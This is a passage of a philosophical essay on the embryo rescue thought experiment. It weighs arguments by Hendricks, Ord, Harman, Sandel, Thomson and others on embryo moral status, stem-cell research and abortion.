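Hendricks holds that *E* is equally likely whether or not embryos are persons. If both likelihoods are 95%, someone who began 50% confident that embryos are persons stays 50% confident, so the intuition is no evidence about personhood.

Suppose, for illustration, that the intuition is 60% likely if embryos are persons and 95% likely if they are not. Someone who began 50% sure that embryos are persons should then be about 39% sure, since 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.475) ≈ 0.39. Someone who began 90% sure should still be about 85% sure. The intuition should therefore make an undecided person more doubtful of equal status, but it would not refute a confident believer.

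Whether the two likelihoods differ depends on how far we trust moral reflection. Embryos look and behave the same on both hypotheses, so the intuition can be less likely under *H* only if people have some ability to notice that a being is a person despite its appearance. They seem to have some, since many people, including perhaps most of the Israeli patients, conclude that embryos are persons. Any psychological obstacle Hendricks has found can therefore be overcome. He could answer that these people reached their belief by argument or from religious teaching, and that saving the child still *feels* right to them. But he says only that embryos' personhood is "very difficult" to believe, and his conclusion requires the two likelihoods to be exactly equal. It seems more reasonable to treat the intuition as weak evidence than as none.

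Learning that millions of people share the intuition would not make it much stronger evidence. If each person's intuition were independent of the others, a second one would lower the undecided reader's belief again, from 39% to about 29%, and a few dozen would bring it close to zero. But if the same psychological mechanism produces the intuition in everyone, a second person's report adds almost nothing, just as a second visitor to the factory who sees red widgets under the same lights adds nothing to the first visitor's report.

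### When believers are inconsistent

In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord made an argument from natural embryo loss that parallels Tomlinson's charge that opponents of abortion don't believe what they say. According to Ord's figures, as reported by Hershenov, miscarriage kills more than 220 million embryos a year, compared with 56 million deaths from all other causes. Ord argues that people who think embryos have full moral status should therefore treat miscarriage as one of the world's greatest problems, but few do. Hershenov replies that preventing a miscarriage often means conceiving at another time or with a different egg or sperm, which creates a different embryo instead of saving the first. That reply does not cover treatments that would save an existing embryo. Hershenov admits that his explanations don't account for all of the indifference, and says that opponents of abortion should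 support more research into some kinds of prevention.

Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger (2020) argue in *Pro-Life Hypocrisy* that inconsistency arguments against opponents of abortion don't matter. They find a common pattern in these arguments, in which the critic specifies what a consistent opponent of abortion would do, asserts that opponents fail to do it, and concludes that they are inconsistent.

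A rescuer's choice doesn't determine what an embryo is. *What Is an Embryo Worth?*, a reply to Tomlinson on the Christian website Desiring God, imagines an abolitionist in the 1860s who saves the family dog instead of a slave from a fire. His choice might expose what he believed about slaves, but it would not change what the slave was. Similarly, people who believe embryos and children have equal status but would save the child in every fire may have a false belief about embryos, or a true one they fail to live up to. They could become consistent by giving up the belief or by saving the embryos, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which they should do.

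## Does the choice of whom to save show whom we may kill?

Suppose, despite these objections, that choosing the child shows that embryos have a lower moral status than children. Most people who use the case also want to conclude that scientists may destroy embryos for research, or that women may have abortions. The Boston Pilot's *Fire in the clinic!* describes supporters of stem-cell research who argue that because we would save a newborn over 5,000 embryos, killing embryos cannot be as bad as killing children. But the rescuer only fails to save the embryos from a fire that kills them, while a scientist who takes stem cells from a six-day-old embryo destroys it.

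### Organs from a comatose patient

George and Tollefsen make this objection in Public Discourse. They point out that people who would save a five-year-old girl before three comatose patients would not think it right to kill one of the patients to get her an organ. Similarly, a grandfather might reasonably save his own family's embryos rather than a stranger's child, but it would be wrong for him to kill that child to get a heart for his grandson. Harvard Magazine's *Debating the Moral Status of the Embryo* reports an earlier version in which George used terminally ill adults in deep comas. The later version is better because nobody can explain the choice by saying that the patients were dying anyway.

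The example shows that even if I may leave him to die to save her, it doesn't follow that I may kill him to save her. George and Tollefsen's stronger claim that "choices to kill are always devaluing choices" goes too far. A woman who kills an attacker to save her own life need not think his life is worth less than hers.

### The fireproof freezer

Hershenov describes a fire in which saving the baby does require killing the embryos. The embryos are inside a fireproof freezer and will survive if the rescuer leaves them alone. The baby is on the floor, and the only way to put out the fire is to open the freezer and douse the flames with the liquid that keeps the embryos frozen. Hershenov says it is "not obvious" to him that the rescuer may do this. He is even less sure when the baby is the frozen one from his earlier example.

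This case tests what we may do to embryos better than the original fire does, and it needs only one embryo. If an embryo had the same status as a child, throwing the liquid would be wrong, just as it would be if the liquid were keeping another child alive. That would be true whether or not rescuers have a duty to save the greater number. Many people who would save the child in Tomlinson's fire would probably throw the liquid too, and the only contrary evidence Hershenov offers is his own hesitation.

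Still, someone could throw the liquid without thinking that embryos have a lower status. In *How Is the Ethics of Stem Cell Research Different* (2007), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes a remote hospital whose only generator will fail in two hours. It powers the life support of a man in a coma, who would recover fully if help came in time, but help is many hours away. Another man arrives having a heart attack, and the staff could save him by using the generator to run a defibrillator. Harman thinks this is permissible even though it kills the man in the coma, because he is almost certain to die soon anyway.

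Spare embryos that nobody will transfer to a uterus are in much the same position as the man in the coma. A clean test would need embryos likely to be born, but then their parents' loss would be another reason not to throw the liquid.

### Does a lower status weaken the objection to killing?

A supporter of embryo research can agree with everything George and Tollefsen say about the comatose patients but reply that those patients are persons. The rule that protects the patients may not apply to embryos if embryos have a lower status. Most people who would never kill one person to benefit another accept killing mice to develop medicines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, most opponents of the research believe the constraint against killing innocent persons for the good of society applies to embryos. If embryos aren't persons, these opponents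 need a different objection.

The reply is correct, but it removes only one objection. A being can matter less than a child and still matter too much to destroy for an experiment that may produce nothing useful.

Harman denies that a low status weakens the objection at all. In her view, gnats and fish give us weak moral reasons because nothing very bad can happen to them, not because harm to them counts for less. She imagines that she can save a rabbit from a fatal fall only by rushing past a man and bruising him. She thinks she should save the rabbit, so a grave harm to a lesser being can outweigh a slight harm to a person. An embryo can lose a whole life as a person, and Harman thinks few harms are worse. She concludes that if embryos have any moral status, that loss gives us a very strong moral reason.

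The rabbit example doesn't establish this. Even if we counted harm to a rabbit at a hundredth of the same harm to a person, a rabbit's death could still outweigh a person's bruise. Harman's estimate of the embryo's loss is also open to dispute. Liao explained the choice in the fire by saying that a being with no psychological ties to its future loses less by dying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan similarly holds that a future good matters less to a being now if its present and future selves are less closely connected. If either is right, an embryo loses little by dying, so the objection to killing it is weaker.

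### What Sandel needs to add

Sandel's middle position, that an embryo is neither a thing nor a person, rules out using embryos however we like. He compares the embryo to a sequoia. A hiker who carves his initials in the tree fails to respect it, he argues, but we can respect a forest and still fell some of its trees for a weighty enough purpose. Sandel concludes that using six-day-old embryos to cure disease is "a noble exercise of our human ingenuity". He would license the research and restrict the trade in eggs and sperm. According to Boston Review, American guidelines from 1999 also held that embryos are not persons but deserve respect.

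Damschen and Schönecker object that even if embryos are not full persons, it doesn't follow that scientists may kill them. That would follow only if nothing short of full personhood could protect something from being killed for research. They say that Sandel himself rejects that premise and gives no criterion for deciding when a being's status is low enough to permit killing it.

Sandel's argument is missing a step, as his critics say, but he is not inconsistent. He says that beings other than persons can deserve respect, but he does not say that respect always rules out destroying them. He needs a further premise, roughly that we may destroy a being that is not a person for an important enough purpose, and that curing diseases such as Parkinson's is important enough to justify destroying embryos.

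The sequoia only partly supports the first half of that premise, since a felled tree does not lose a chance to become someone. For the second half, Sandel can use his argument about IVF. He cites a count of about 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics and argues that if creating and discarding embryos to help infertile couples is acceptable, then so is creating and sacrificing them to cure disease, since that purpose is at least as important. This argument doesn't depend on the fire case, and it will persuade only people who accept IVF in which embryos are created and discarded.

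In *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, McMahan argues that none of us was ever an embryo, so killing one "merely prevents one of us from existing". That would make destroying an embryo more like deciding not to conceive than like killing a child. George and Tollefsen hold that each of us did begin as an embryo. A rescuer's choice of whom to save from a fire doesn't settle which view is right.

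### Thomson's violinist

Defenders of abortion don't need the embryo rescue case, because one of their best-known arguments grants that a fetus is a person. In *A Defense of Abortion*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) says that a newly fertilised egg is no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree, but she accepts the opposite for the sake of argument. She asks you to imagine waking up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist whose kidneys have failed. Only your blood type can help him, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped you. He needs to stay connected to you for nine months to recover, and will die if you unplug yourself before then.

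Thomson thinks staying plugged in to the violinist would be a great kindness, but you don't have to do it. His right to life doesn't give him a right to use your kidneys. Similarly, if only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand could cure her of a fatal illness, she would have no right to make him fly in and provide it. She also rejects the rule that one must always let a person die rather than kill. If the strain on your kidneys were going to kill you within a month, she thinks you would be allowed to unplug yourself, even though that would kill the violinist. So George and Tollefsen's point that abortion is killing does not by itself show that it is wrong.

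The usual objection is that most pregnant women were not kidnapped, and that a woman who chose to have sex is responsible for the fetus's need of her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abortion gives a reply. Suppose you had known about the kidnappers and could have stayed safely at home, but hired bodyguards and went about your life, and the bodyguards failed. It seems you would still be allowed to unplug yourself. This case is closer to that of a woman whose contraception failed than to that of a woman who used none.

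In *Abortion Bans and Cruelty*, Kamm argues that what the doctrine of double effect permits also helps to justify abortion, even if the fetus is a person. The doctrine distinguishes intending a death from only foreseeing it.

### Embryos created to be destroyed

Harman argues that creating embryos in order to destroy them for research is harder to justify than abortion, though it may look easier because the embryos are less developed and the cures could save many lives. Suppose that embryos are persons. Thomson's defence of abortion relies on the burden of pregnancy, but nobody has to carry an embryo in a laboratory dish. The scientists create a being that will need help, knowing that it will get none, when they could have avoided this by not creating it. Harman argues that the benefit to patients does not justify this, any more than saving five patients would justify killing a healthy person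 for their organs.

She thinks embryos left over from IVF are different because they already exist and have almost no chance of being born. Destroying them therefore takes little from them, and the benefits of research could justify destroying them even if they were persons. She concedes that this needs more argument, because an assassin isn't excused by the fact that a second assassin was about to shoot the same victim. People who believe embryos have equal status could add that the embryos' prospects are poor only because nobody will carry them.

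Harman herself supports both kinds of research because she thinks the embryos involved have no moral status. On her "Ever Conscious View", a living being has moral status only if it is conscious at some time in its life. An embryo that will become a child already has moral status, while an identical one that scientists will destroy next week has none.

This view has the odd consequence that embryos left behind in the burning clinic never had any moral status, because they will never be conscious. If the rescuer had taken them and they had been born, they would have had moral status all along. The rescuer's choice therefore could not reveal a status that the embryos had independently of it, because the choice helps to determine their status.

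### Two mistaken operations

In *The Pregnancy Rescue Case*, Hendricks uses the rescue method to argue against abortion. A nurse can stop only one of two mistaken operations, each on a woman who is 99 days pregnant. A doctor is about to perform an abortion on Sarah, who is in a permanent coma and never knew that she was pregnant. Judy came for an abortion and is under anaesthetic, but her doctor is about to perform liposuction. Their country's law bans abortion from the hundredth day of pregnancy unless the woman's life is in danger. It also bans abortion on any day when she has had another operation. If the nurse stops Sarah's abortion, Judy will have the liposuction, miss the deadline and have to stay pregnant.

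Hendricks argues as follows:

1. The nurse should save the fetus from being killed rather than save Judy from an unwanted pregnancy.
2. A typical abortion involves a choice between the same two things.
3. Therefore typical abortions are wrong.

He says this holds whether or not a fetus is a person. He bases the first premise on the answers of people he has asked, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal and that he could be wrong about how many people would disagree.

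The number of fetuses saved may also affect some people's answers. If the nurse stops Sarah's abortion, both fetuses survive, but if she goes to Judy, both die.

The Journal of Medical Ethics (2024) printed two replies in the same issue. Replying to Hendricks, Nathan William Davies does not dispute the first premise but rejects the second. In a typical abortion, nobody operates on a woman without her consent, and one woman's wishes about her pregnancy do not conflict with another's. Davies suggests that people may save Sarah's fetus because Sarah might not have wanted an abortion. To test this, he proposes asking the same people what they would do if Sarah had wanted an abortion, and what they would do if she had been indifferent. Suppose 90 out of 100 people would stop the abortion in the original case, but only 50 would if Sarah had been indifferent. Then the possibility that she would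 have objected was decisive for 40 of them.

Alex Gillham wrote the other reply, *Four problems for the pregnancy rescue case*. In *The pregnancy rescue case versus typical abortion* (2024), Gillham argues that Sarah's abortion differs from a typical one in at least two morally relevant ways, so a typical abortion could be permissible even if Sarah's would be wrong. William Simkulet replied later in 2024 that this is a false dilemma because the nurse could save both the woman and the fetus. He also points out that Thomson put a person in the fetus's place to show that personhood didn't settle the matter, whereas Hendricks never replaces the fetus with a non-person.

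Thomson's violinist example suggests another reply. Imagine that a nurse can either stop a doctor from killing one violinist by mistake or free a patient who will otherwise spend nine months plugged into another violinist to keep him alive. She should surely stop the killing, since losing a life is worse than losing nine months. Yet if Thomson is right, the patient may still unplug himself. What a bystander should prevent first doesn't determine what the person bearing the burden may refuse. Hendricks disagrees with Thomson and argues in *My Body Not My Choice* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that typical abortions are wrong if fetuses are persons. But he needs that separate argument, because the nurse's choice is compatible with Thomson's view.
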